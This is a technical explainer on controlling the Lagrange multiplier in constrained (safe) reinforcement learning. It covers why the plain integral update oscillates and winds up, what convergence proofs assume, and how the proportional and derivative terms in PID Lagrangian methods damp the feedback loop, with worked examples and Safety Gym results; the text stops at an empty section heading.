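# Feedback control of constraint weights during safe reinforcement learning

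## Constrained reinforcement learning and the weight on the penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and training makes well-scored behaviour more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unwanted events, and sets a limit on it. Methods usually combine the two by multiplying the cost by a weight and subtracting the result from the reward. If the weight is too small, the system exceeds the limit, and if it is too large, the system earns little reward. Nobody knows the right weight beforehand, so many methods adjust it during training based on the measured cost.

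A common test case is Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, in which a simulated robot named Point has to reach a goal area on a flat floor. Point can turn and can drive forwards or backwards. Each time it arrives, the goal moves to a new random spot. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The task's documentation page lists eight hazards at level 1, which are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal and a bonus for reaching it. Each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost, and the customary limit is an average of 25 per episode, so one slow crossing can use up much of the allowance.

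Hazards often lie on the way to the goal, and driving around them takes time. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a policy trained on this task for reward alone spent about 48 steps per episode in hazards, 1.93 times the limit.

### The constrained problem

A policy, written π, is the system under training, seen as a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. In all the work discussed here the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters. The return J(π) is the total reward the policy collects in an episode, on average. J_C(π) is the total cost, averaged in the same way, and d is the cost limit. (Some papers discount rewards and costs that come later in the episode. The robot benchmarks mostly report plain sums.) A policy is feasible if J_C(π) is at most d. The problem is then:

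maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The formal setting for constrained reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, one or more cost functions, and a limit for each cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed it as the standard formalism for safe exploration, arguing that a designer should specify the task and the safety requirement separately. The limit usually applies to the average cost over episodes, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still exceed the limit in some episodes. Researchers have also studied stricter constraints, such as a limit on the probability of a bad episode.

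To solve the problem with ordinary reinforcement learning, one folds the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training searches for the policy that maximizes L while adjusting the multiplier λ to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the limit, J_C(π) − d is positive and increasing λ lowers L without bound, so no infeasible policy can be the solution. If a policy is under the limit, J_C(π) − d is negative and L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The solution is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return.

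The multiplier is the amount of reward deducted per unit of cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains it with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine once, and if trips pay well enough, driving recklessly pays more than driving safely. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate instead, and the fine rises until the car meets that rate.

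As an invented example for the Point robot, suppose a direct policy has return 25 and cost 48, and a careful one has return 20 and cost 23. The careful policy has 5 units less return and 25 units less cost, so the two are equally good at λ = 0.2. Training favours the direct policy when λ is below 0.2 and the careful one when it is above. With a fixed λ, the limit d has no effect on training, because the term λd is the same for every policy. The limit can affect training only through the choice of λ, whether a person or an algorithm makes it.

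### Why a fixed price is hard to choose

At the cost limit, the right multiplier is roughly the extra return that one more unit of permitted cost would allow. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the slope of the frontier that plots the best achievable return against cost. Where the slope is steep, tightening the limit slightly loses a lot of return. Their sweep over fixed multipliers showed that the slope differs between tasks and between limits on the same task. Finding the multiplier this way requires training many policies to map the frontier. Spoor and colleagues quote an earlier paper's statement that finding the best multiplier "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

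The right multiplier also depends on the scale of the reward. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) considers two tasks that are identical except that one multiplies every reward by a constant. The best policy is the same in both, but the multiplier that produces it is scaled by that constant. In the example above, multiplying the rewards by ten moves the break-even value of λ from 0.2 to 2. A designer who changes the size of the goal bonus therefore also changes how heavily a given λ weighs the penalty relative to the reward, perhaps without noticing.

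The right penalty weight λ changes even within one training run. Stooke and colleagues point out that the upward pressure on cost changes as the policy learns to collect reward. An untrained robot enters hazards by accident, while a skilled one can cut through them on purpose because the shortcut earns more reward. There is no reason to expect the same λ to suit both stages. Ray and colleagues add that a fixed weight, even one that eventually produces a safe policy, does not account for a requirement to stay safe during training.

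People choose fixed penalty weights by training repeatedly with different values. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who argue in *Position* for constraints over fixed penalties, give the example of training a network that must have at least half its parameters equal to zero. A bisection search over the penalty weight needed seven full training runs to meet this requirement without overshooting it badly.

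They also show that for some problems no fixed weight works. Their example is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the x at which sin(x) equals ε. With a fixed weight c, the problem becomes minimizing cos(x) + c·sin(x). If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but gives the worst possible value of the objective. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie. No weight gives the solution because the penalized objective is concave on this interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. An adjustable weight did reach the solution at every level they tried, provided the update rule had enough damping.

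The toy problem shows that this second difficulty can occur, but it is unclear how often it does in deep reinforcement learning. The more common complaint is the effort that tuning takes. Ramirez and colleagues accept a fixed penalty as a reasonable choice, instead of a constraint, when a quantity is a soft preference with no particular level it must meet.

### Training as a feedback loop

If the weight has to change during training, there must be a rule for changing it. Engineers usually handle such problems with a feedback loop. They measure a quantity, compare it with a target, use the difference to decide how strongly to act on the system that produces the quantity, and repeat.

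A driver rolling down a long hill has only a brake and wants to stay at or below 50 km/h. The hill corresponds to the pull of the reward, which keeps driving the cost up, and the brake corresponds to the multiplier λ. The brake can only slow the car, just as λ can never be negative. The other parts correspond as follows, using the formulation of Stooke and colleagues.

| Part of the loop | Car on the hill | Safe reinforcement learning |
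|---|---|---|
| Target | 50 km/h | The cost limit d |
| Measurement | Speedometer reading | Average cost over the latest episodes, an estimate of J_C |
| Error | Speed minus 50 | J_C − d |
| Controller | The driver's rule for using the brake | The rule that computes λ from the errors so far |
| Controller's output | Pressure on the brake | The multiplier λ |
| Controlled system | The car on its slope | The policy and the algorithm that updates it |

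In training, each pass through the feedback loop runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, averages their cost, computes a new λ, and updates the policy with the cost weighted by λ. This differs from controlling a car's speed in two ways. A speedometer is nearly exact, but the average cost is a noisier measurement, since Ray and colleagues' batches of 30,000 steps for the simpler robots contain only 30 episodes. Engineers can also write an equation for how a car responds to its brake, but nobody has one for how a neural network's average cost will respond to a change in λ.

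The driver could use the brake in three ways, and controllers commonly add them together. The proportional term brakes in proportion to the current excess speed, lightly at 52 km/h and harder at 60. It reacts at once, but on a steady downhill slope it can't hold the car at 50, because it applies no braking at that speed and the car accelerates again. The car settles somewhere above 50, where the excess produces just enough braking to offset the slope.

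The integral term removes that leftover excess. The driver presses a little harder for every second spent above 50 and eases off a little for every second below it, so the pressure reflects the accumulated error and stops changing only when the speed is 50. But the pressure takes time to build up and release, so a controller with only this term tends to oscillate.

The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. If the driver is at 45 km/h and gaining speed quickly, he or she brakes before exceeding the limit. In Stooke and colleagues' version for safe reinforcement learning, this term acts only when the cost is rising.

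Each term has a gain, a number that sets how strongly it acts: K_P for the proportional term, K_I for the integral and K_D for the derivative. The standard rule for updating a multiplier is a controller with only the integral term.

### The algorithms, tasks and language models in the experiments

Most of the experiments update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO is a policy-gradient method. It runs the policy, estimates how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average in that situation, and shifts the parameters to make the better actions more probable. A large shift based on one batch can ruin a policy, so PPO clips the objective to remove the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20 per cent either way,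 before it collects fresh data. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, though the second average is negative because of a single task. With a multiplier λ, the update follows the gradient of J − λJ_C. Stooke and colleagues divide this gradient by 1 + λ to keep the steps from growing with λ. Reward and cost then have equal weight at λ = 1, and cost has nine tenths of the weight at λ = 9.

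The robot tasks come from Safety Gym, by Ray and colleagues, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues. A name such as PointGoal1 gives the robot, the task and the level. The original robots are Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. The tasks are to reach a goal, press the correct button or push a box. Higher levels have more densely packed hazards, fragile vases and other obstacles, and the layout changes every episode. Safety-Gymnasium's additions include velocity tasks, where running faster earns more reward but the cost constrains speed. How far an agent exceeds the cost limit when trained for reward alone varies widely between tasks. PPO trained this way ended at 1.3 times the limit on DoggoPush1 and at 38 times the limit on the humanoid velocity task. Enforcing the limit also reduces the return. Over the 18 constrained tasks of the original benchmark, PPO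 with an adjusted multiplier kept 24 per cent of the unconstrained return, on a normalized average, while the excess cost fell to under 3 per cent of its unconstrained level.

Developers use the same method to fine-tune language models. The model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, and the response is the action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of several responses is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they run reinforcement learning on the language model with the reward model's score as the reward. This recipe is now one of several training stages, which also include reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

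The last step normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, the model from which fine-tuning starts. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y), over responses y drawn from π

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives two possible responses a probability of one half each, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. If the policy always gives the first response, it is about 0.69 nats. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a survey, presents this stage as a KL-regularized problem, in which the goal is to maximize the average score minus β times the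 KL divergence. The weight β, called the KL coefficient, raises the same difficulty as λ. Schulman and colleagues had already met this difficulty in robot control, where β weights the distance between the policies before and after an update. They found it hard to choose one value that worked well on different problems, or even throughout a single problem.

Designers use the drift penalty because the reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and says this is why such training is prone to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after the true quality of the responses has stopped improving. A cost is also a proxy. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constrained reinforcement learning merely moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost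 function, where mistakes do just as much damage. They answer that developers can learn cost functions from human judgments too, and conjecture that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" will carry over from task to task better than a reward function does. This is a fair argument for keeping the two functions separate, but the objection still applies when the cost function itself is wrong, because the loop can hold only the measured cost at its limit.

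## The standard multiplier update and why it oscillates

The most common controller for λ is one line long. After each batch of episodes, training measures the average cost J_C and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(J_C − d))

The plain multiplier update subtracts the limit from the batch average, multiplies the result by the gain K_I, and adds it to λ. With a gain of 0.01 and a limit of 25, a batch that averages 48 raises λ by 0.23 and a batch that averages 20 lowers it by 0.05. Spoor and colleagues trace the update's use in reinforcement learning to a 2005 paper by Vivek Borkar.

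### Where the rule comes from

For each λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach:

D(λ) = max over π of [J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)]

D is the dual function. For a feasible policy, J_C − d is zero or negative, so the bracket is at least the return. D(λ) is therefore never below the best feasible return, and the dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound.

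Each of the two invented policies for the Point robot gives a straight line in λ. With a cost limit of 25, the line is 25 − 23λ for the direct policy (return 25, cost 48) and 20 + 2λ for the careful one (return 20, cost 23). D is the higher of the two lines at each λ, so it falls until λ = 0.2, where both equal 20.4, and then rises. More policies would add more lines, but the maximum of any set of straight lines is convex, so any local minimum of D is also a global minimum, however complicated the policies are.

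The slope of D at a given λ is the negative of the excess cost of the best policy for that λ. It is −23 to the left of 0.2 and +2 to the right. A gradient-descent step of size K_I on D thus adds K_I times that excess cost to λ, and the max keeps λ from going negative. The plain update is the same step, except that it uses the excess cost of the current, partly trained policy instead of the best one.

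Descending D is worthwhile only if its minimum equals the best feasible return. In the example, the minimum is 20.4 but the careful policy earns 20. Mixing the two policies closes this gap, since a robot that takes the direct route in 8 per cent of episodes has an average cost of exactly 25 and a return of 20.4. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the minimum always equals the best feasible return when such mixtures are allowed, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. The core of the proof is the same mixing. For any two policies, there is a third whose time in each state and action is a weighted average of theirs, so its return and cost are weighted averages too.

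The theorem covers arbitrary policies. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by a quantity proportional to the network's error in approximating the required policy. They concede that commonly used networks are often too inflexible to make this bound small, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

### A running sum of past errors

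Write e for the error J_C − d. If λ starts at 0 and the max never comes into play, then after k batches

λ = K_I(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k)

Stooke and colleagues point out that this update is pure integral control. Like the driver's integral term, it leaves no steady excess. But λ depends on the whole history of training, and *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) identifies this dependence as the source of its overshoot.

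After the cost has exceeded the limit and started to fall, the error stays positive until the cost returns to the limit. λ therefore keeps rising until then, however fast the cost is falling. At that point the penalty is at its strongest, though a weaker one would hold the cost steady, so the cost drops well below the limit. The error is now negative, and λ shrinks until the cost rises back to the limit, when the penalty is at its weakest.

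In a steady oscillation, λ therefore lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues recorded this pattern on DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200, where λ and the cost oscillated throughout training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also attributes the oscillations to an integral-type multiplier that lags while the policy drifts, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes them to adjustments that come too late for rapid shifts in the policy's behaviour.

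### The damped oscillator

The mathematics is older than deep reinforcement learning. In 1988, Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied neural networks that had to minimize a quantity f(x) while holding another, g(x), at zero. For the present problem, x stands for the policy's parameters, f for the negative of the return, and g for J_C − d. An inequality constraint behaves like this as long as λ stays above zero. In continuous time the two updates are

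x′ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ′ = K_I g

where a prime marks the rate of change over training and ∇ the gradient with respect to the parameters. Platt and Barr note that the plus sign in the second equation is essential. Ordinary gradient descent on both variables would fail, because it could lower the objective for ever by sending λ to plus or minus infinity.

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

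x″ + A x′ + K_I g ∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The first term is inertia, which neither update has by itself. It appears because the cost sets how fast λ changes and λ sets how fast the parameters change, so the cost controls the parameters' acceleration. The second term is the friction, whose strength depends on A, the curvature of the objective and the constraint. The third term is the spring, which pulls the parameters back toward the constraint with a stiffness proportional to K_I.

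Platt and Barr prove convergence with an energy argument. They define the energy as ½|x′|² + ½K_I g², which is the kinetic energy plus the energy in the spring. Its rate of change is −x′ᵀA x′. If A is positive definite, meaning that this rate is negative for every direction of movement, the energy falls to zero and the system comes to rest with the constraint satisfied, provided the parameters and λ stay bounded.

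A is always positive definite for quadratic objectives with linear constraints, but not in general. In one of Platt and Barr's examples, on decoding noisy signals, the objective was linear and the plain method oscillated without damping. For a policy network, the curvature has no guaranteed sign and changes during training.

### A worked example

Suppose the pursuit of reward would by itself carry the cost toward 60, covering a tenth of the remaining distance per iteration, and that each unit of λ pushes the cost down by 1 per iteration. The limit is 25, and λ is 0 when the cost crosses it. In terms of the error e,

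e′ = 0.1(35 − e) − λ

λ′ = K_I e

Combining them as before gives

e″ + 0.1e′ + K_I e = 0

with e = 0 and e′ = 3.5 at the start. When K_I is above 0.0025 the solution oscillates:

e(t) = (3.5/ω) exp(−0.05t) sin(ωt), where ω = √(K_I − 0.0025)

Take K_I = 0.05. The cost peaks near 36.5 after about 6 iterations and is back at the limit after 14. λ peaks at that moment, near 5.2, although the value that would hold the cost at the limit is 3.5. The cost then sinks to about 19.4, comes up through the limit again around iteration 29, and peaks a second time near 27.7. (The multiplier's peak trails the cost's by 8 iterations, slightly more than a quarter of the 29-iteration period. The lag is exactly 90 degrees only without damping.)

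An obvious response is to raise K_I so that the penalty arrives sooner.

| K_I | Highest cost | Highest λ | Period (iterations) | Iterations for the swings to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44.1 | 4.1 | 73 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 29 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 31.6 | 6.0 | 14 | 14 |

The swings in cost get smaller and shorter, but they don't die out any faster, because their decay follows exp(−0.05t), which does not contain K_I. All the damping comes from the 0.1 in the first equation, which reflects a property of the task: the upward drift weakens as the cost approaches 60. If the drift were a constant 3.5 per iteration, there would be no damping, and with K_I = 0.05 the cost would swing between about 9 and 41 forever. Adding a proportional term to the controller supplies damping that does not depend on the task.

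Platt and Barr report that, in their general system, strengthening the constraint increases both the frequency of oscillation and the time to convergence.

The table also shows that the peak of λ rises with K_I, toward 7, or twice the final value. A faster integral controller therefore reduces swings in the cost but increases swings in the multiplier, and the experiments by Stooke and colleagues fit this. As they raised K_I on DoggoGoal2, the oscillations in cost became smaller and quicker until they disappeared, probably because they had become too small to distinguish from noise. But the return fell at high gains. In runs on DoggoButton1, the weight on the cost jumped between its extremes within a few iterations at K_I = 0.1 but moved slowly at 0.001. Stooke and colleagues attribute the lower return to these jumps, which leave the policy little chance to learn steadily from reward.

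### Windup, clipping and the starting value

The overshoot is worse after a long violation. Suppose the cost stays at 45 for 50 iterations because the policy has not yet found a way around the hazards. With K_I = 0.05, λ climbs by 1 each iteration and reaches 50. Once the policy learns the detour, λ can shrink by at most 1.25 per iteration, because the cost cannot fall below 0 and so the error cannot fall below −25. λ needs at least 37 iterations to get back to 3.5, during which training penalizes hazards far more than the limit requires. Recovery is slower with a tighter limit, and with a limit of zero λ can never come down because the error is never negative.

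Engineers call this windup. IEEE's *Windup* describes the usual cause, an actuator that has reached its physical maximum while the integral term keeps accumulating error. In the car example, the driver has already pressed the pedal to the floor. Something similar happens when the policy update divides by 1 + λ. Raising λ from 9 to 50 then increases the cost's share of the weight only from 90 to 98 per cent, but λ has to fall by those 41 units before the penalty eases noticeably.

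Sohrabi and colleagues measured the effect of such overshoot in a different problem, training an image classifier in which each layer may use at most 30 per cent of its connections. With the plain update, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below that limit, and accuracy on the training images was 92.0 per cent. Resetting λ to zero whenever a constraint was satisfied raised the accuracy to 95.0 per cent, though some layers ended slightly over the limit. The reset is poorly suited to reinforcement learning, where a single lucky batch of episodes would remove the whole penalty. By contrast, a rule that ignores negative errors cannot bring an outdated multiplier down, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making*.

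Clipping at zero prevents windup in the other direction. An untrained robot might spend its first 100 iterations at a cost of 5. Without the clip, and with the same gain of 0.05, λ would reach −100. The policy would then be rewarded for entering hazards, and it would take a long violation to bring λ back to zero. *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) gives the unbounded fall of the stored sum while the constraint is inactive as a reason why an unclipped integrator is unsuitable for inequality constraints. In the plain update λ is itself the stored sum, so one clip is enough. Controllers that store the sum separately need another rule. *BCPPO* (2026) stops adding to the sum when λ is at its upper or lower bound and the error would push it further out. The paper adds that using this rule does not establish convergence.

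In the worked example with K_I = 0.05, starting with a high λ as a precaution barely reduces the peak cost. If λ is 10 when the cost is at the limit, the cost first drops to about 4, with a considerable loss of reward. The multiplier falls while the cost is below the limit, and is down to 0.3 by the time the cost returns to it. The cost then peaks at 35.4, compared with 36.5 when λ starts at zero.

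Starting λ at its correct value does not help much if the policy is untrained. With λ starting at 3.5 and the cost at 5, the negative errors reduce λ to 0.2 before the cost first reaches the limit, and the cost then peaks at 35.8. Stooke and colleagues note more generally that λ can leave its optimal value even after a lucky initialization, because each iteration only partly optimizes the policy.

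### What the convergence proofs assume

Papers cite proofs that the plain update converges. These proofs are sound, but they apply to a slower loop than the one people usually run.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, update the policy and the multiplier in parallel. Their proof requires both step sizes to shrink during training, with the ratio of the multiplier's step to the policy's tending to zero. Steps of 1/k for λ and 1/k^0.6 for the policy would meet this condition, and by iteration 10,000 the multiplier's step would be 2.5 per cent of the policy's. λ is then nearly constant while the policy adapts to it, as the dual derivation assumes. Experiments often keep the multiplier's step size, K_I, constant, which violates the condition.

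Under these assumptions training converges to a fixed point, which may be only locally optimal. To show that this point is feasible, Tessler and colleagues also assume that every local minimum of the cost is within the limit. But a robot could settle into a way of moving that has a cost of 40 per episode, above the limit, where every small change raises the cost. Raising λ would then only hold the robot there more firmly. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments on six simulated robots, with average motor torque limited to 25 per cent, three finished slightly over the limit (25.2, 26.0 and 26.7 per cent) and one finished far below it, at 15.2 per cent.

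Paternain and colleagues analyse a nested procedure. For each λ, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains until the policy is within some tolerance of the best Lagrangian value for that λ, and then λ is updated. The procedure needs at most (λ₀ − λ*)²/(2K_Iε) updates of λ, where λ₀ is the starting value, λ* the optimal one and ε the desired accuracy. A smaller K_I reduces the final error but raises this bound. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may take too much computation, because each update requires its own training run, and that practitioners instead update the policy and λ in parallel.

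Their theorem bounds how far D(λ) ends up from the best feasible return, but it does not bound the cost of the policy at that λ. In the two-policy example, D(0.19) is 20.63, only 0.23 above the optimum, yet the best policy at λ = 0.19 is the direct one, with a cost of 48. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses problems like this, where knowing the right multiplier is not enough to determine which policy to use.

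A slow multiplier also makes violations last longer. To climb from zero to its final value λ*, the multiplier needs errors that add up to λ*/K_I, whichever policy optimizer is used. In the worked example, the excess cost summed over iterations must reach 70 when K_I = 0.05 and 3,500 when K_I = 0.001. At the lower gain, the cost does not oscillate. It rises to about 54, then falls slowly, and comes within one unit of the limit only after some 340 iterations. Stooke and colleagues also conclude from the proofs that if the multiplier must move more slowly than the policy, many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. A guarantee about where training ends up still allows any finite number of violations along the way.

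More recent theory relaxes the requirement of a slow multiplier. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the parallel updates are sensitive to the ratio of the two step sizes, and cites a method that converges with both on the same timescale. The method adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a quadratic penalty on λ. The penalty makes the integrator leak, continually reducing the stored sum by a small amount. This damps the loop but also shifts its resting point. Unless the designer tightens the limit to compensate, the cost has to stay slightly above the intended limit to replace what leaks away.

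## Adding proportional and derivative terms

The plain multiplier update responds only to accumulated error, so all its damping has to come from the task. Stooke and colleagues added the other two controller terms, which respond sooner. Their PID Lagrangian method (PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative) performs four calculations after each batch of episodes:

Δ = J_C − d

∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

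I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the current excess over the limit, ∂ is the rise in cost since the last measurement, and I is the running sum of the excesses. If K_P and K_D are zero, the method reduces to the plain update.

### The algorithm line by line

The clip on I prevents the stored sum from going negative while the cost is under the limit. λ needs its own clip because Δ can be negative even when I is not. Nothing bounds I from above, so a long violation still causes windup. In the earlier example, where the cost stays at 45 for 50 iterations, the integral part of λ still reaches 50. With K_P = 0.35, the proportional term then subtracts at most 8.75, so λ takes at least 30 iterations to return to 3.5, compared with 37 under the plain update.

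The derivative ∂ is one-sided. If it could go negative, a falling cost would reduce the penalty while the policy was still over the limit. It can also make λ positive before the cost reaches the limit, which the plain update cannot do once its stored sum is zero. (As written, the algorithm starts with a previous cost of 0, so an untrained policy with a cost of 48 registers a rise of 48 on the first iteration.)

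Each iteration collects only about 13,300 steps, or roughly 13 episodes, so Stooke and colleagues smooth the inputs to both new terms with exponential moving averages. For the proportional term, the newest batch gets 5 per cent of the weight and the previous average gets 95 per cent. For the derivative term, the weights are 10 and 90 per cent, and the term compares the cost with its value 15 iterations earlier. Smoothing therefore makes the proportional term respond to changes in cost more slowly than it would under the formula alone.

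PPO judges an action by comparing its outcome with a network's prediction of future reward. Earlier methods trained one network to predict the combined score, reward minus λ times cost. Those predictions become outdated whenever λ changes, and a PID controller can change λ quickly. Stooke and colleagues instead predict reward and cost separately and combine the two estimates using the current λ.

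The last component is the division of the policy's objective by 1 + λ. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy follows the gradient

(1 − u)∇J − u∇J_C

*CSPO* (2026), which restates the method, notes that the division does not change the gradient's direction. Stooke and colleagues also applied the division to the plain update, so it cannot explain the differences between the two updates in their experiments. They suggest controlling u directly instead of λ, but leave this to future work.

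### How the proportional term adds damping

Return to the continuous-time equations of Platt and Barr, in which x stands for the policy's parameters and g for the excess cost. With a proportional term, λ changes at the rate

λ′ = K_I g + K_P g′

Substituting this into the equation for x gives

x″ + (A + K_P ∇g∇gᵀ) x′ + K_I g∇g = 0

The proportional term adds K_P ∇g∇gᵀ to the friction. In Platt and Barr's energy argument, this increases the rate of energy loss by K_P(g′)², which is never negative, so any change in the cost, up or down, now removes energy from the oscillation. Parameter changes that don't affect the cost get no extra friction.

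In the worked example, the pursuit of reward pulls the cost toward 60, the limit is 25, and K_I is 0.05. Setting K_P = 0.35 changes the equation for the error from e″ + 0.1e′ + 0.05e = 0 to

e″ + 0.45e′ + 0.05e = 0

The solution, starting from the moment the cost crosses the limit, is

e(t) = 70[exp(−0.2t) − exp(−0.25t)]

This is almost exactly critical damping, the least damping that prevents oscillation. The cost peaks at 30.7, compared with 36.5 before, and then returns to the limit without going below it. Sohrabi and colleagues derive the critical gain for a problem with one parameter and one constraint:

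K_P = (2|a|√K_I − h)/a²

where h is the curvature of the objective and a is the slope of the constraint. The worked example has h = 0.1 and a = 1, so the critical gain is 0.347. Without a proportional term, critical damping would require K_I = 0.0025, which is so slow that the cost would climb much further before λ caught up.

The table compares four controllers in this example, all with K_I = 0.05.

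| K_P | K_D | Highest cost | Highest λ | Iterations until the cost stays within 1 of the limit | Total excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 53 | 136 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 30.7 | 3.6 | 19 | 70 |
| 1 | 0 | 27.9 | 3.5 | 26 | 70 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 30.0 | 3.6 | 21 | 70 |

The last column gives the total excess over all iterations above the limit. The new terms can't reduce it below 70 because they vanish once the cost settles at the limit, so the final λ must come entirely from the stored sum, which has to reach 70. The total is 136 with the plain update because each dip below the limit subtracts from the stored sum, and later violations have to add that amount back.

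Without the integral term, the cost would settle at 32.8 with K_P = 0.35. When the integral term is included, raising K_P to 1 lowers the peak, but the cost takes longer to settle because the small remaining errors accumulate slowly in the integral.

The proportional term also passes measurement noise to λ. Without smoothing and with K_P = 0.35, a batch whose average cost happens to be 5 above the true cost raises λ by 1.75, half its final value. The same batch adds only 0.25 through the integral term.

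### What the derivative term does

With K_D = 1, λ is already positive as the cost approaches the limit. When the cost crosses the limit, the excess and the stored sum are both zero, so λ equals the rate at which the cost is rising. The reward pushes the cost up by 3.5 per iteration and the penalty pushes it down by λ, so the cost rises by 1.75 per iteration, half its former rate.

The table shows that the peak barely changes, however. While the cost is rising, the equation is

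2e″ + 0.45e′ + 0.05e = 0

The derivative term adds inertia, so the cost approaches the limit more slowly but also takes longer to reverse direction. Stooke and colleagues find the same effect in the general equations, where the derivative term weakens both the damping and the restoring force, and adds a force that depends on the curvature of the constraint. They describe the derivative method as predictive but possibly prone to instability.

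Centorrino and colleagues take the derivative gain to infinity for equality constraints. The policy can then move only in directions that leave the constrained quantity unchanged, as in the known method of projected gradient flow. For inequality constraints they use only proportional and integral terms, so their convergence results do not cover the one-sided derivative in the PID Lagrangian method.

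### The 2020 experiments

Stooke and colleagues set the gains by hand and compared the method with the plain update on Safety Gym, using the same version of PPO for both. The plain update caused oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most environments. On DoggoButton1, with K_I = 0.01, adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200.

Experiments on DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, combined integral gains K_I spanning several orders of magnitude with proportional gains K_P of 0, 0.25 or 1. Adding a proportional term made a wide range of integral gains usable. With it, most oscillations shrank to the level of the noise once K_I exceeded 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1.

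To compare settings, they added up the excess cost over all training iterations and ignored iterations under the limit:

total violation = Σ max(0, J_C − d)

On DoggoGoal2, controllers with a proportional term achieved combinations of high final return and low total violation that the plain update did not match at any K_I. A repeat of the sweep covered PointGoal1, CarButton1 and DoggoButton1, with limits of 25, 50 and 200. In all four environments, the proportional term reduced total violation when K_I was below 0.1, but above that the fast integral term dominated.

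Total violation is a better measure than an average learning curve because it counts each run's excesses before averaging, so swings in different runs can't cancel out. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker with an upper limit on its height. The average over several runs looked stable, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. Total violation is still biased, because Stooke and colleagues computed it from noisy batch averages. Even a policy with a true cost exactly at the limit would accumulate some violation.

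A proportional term also avoids the loss of return that comes with a very fast integral term. On DoggoButton1 with a limit of 200, combining a proportional term with K_I = 0.001 damped most of the oscillations and kept the cost weight fairly steady while the return stayed high.

The derivative term worked better in these experiments than in the worked example. On DoggoButton1, it removed the overshoot from both the plain update and the proportional-integral controller. In another test, the cost limit rose after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. With the derivative term, the cost rose toward the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. The slower rise gives a human supervisor more time to intervene but delays use of the higher limit.

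The sweep results, averaged over four runs per setting, are good evidence that a proportional term damps this loop, since the damping appeared with three robots and many integral gains. Evidence about how the method compares with other safe algorithms has to come from other papers.

### Making the gains independent of the reward's scale

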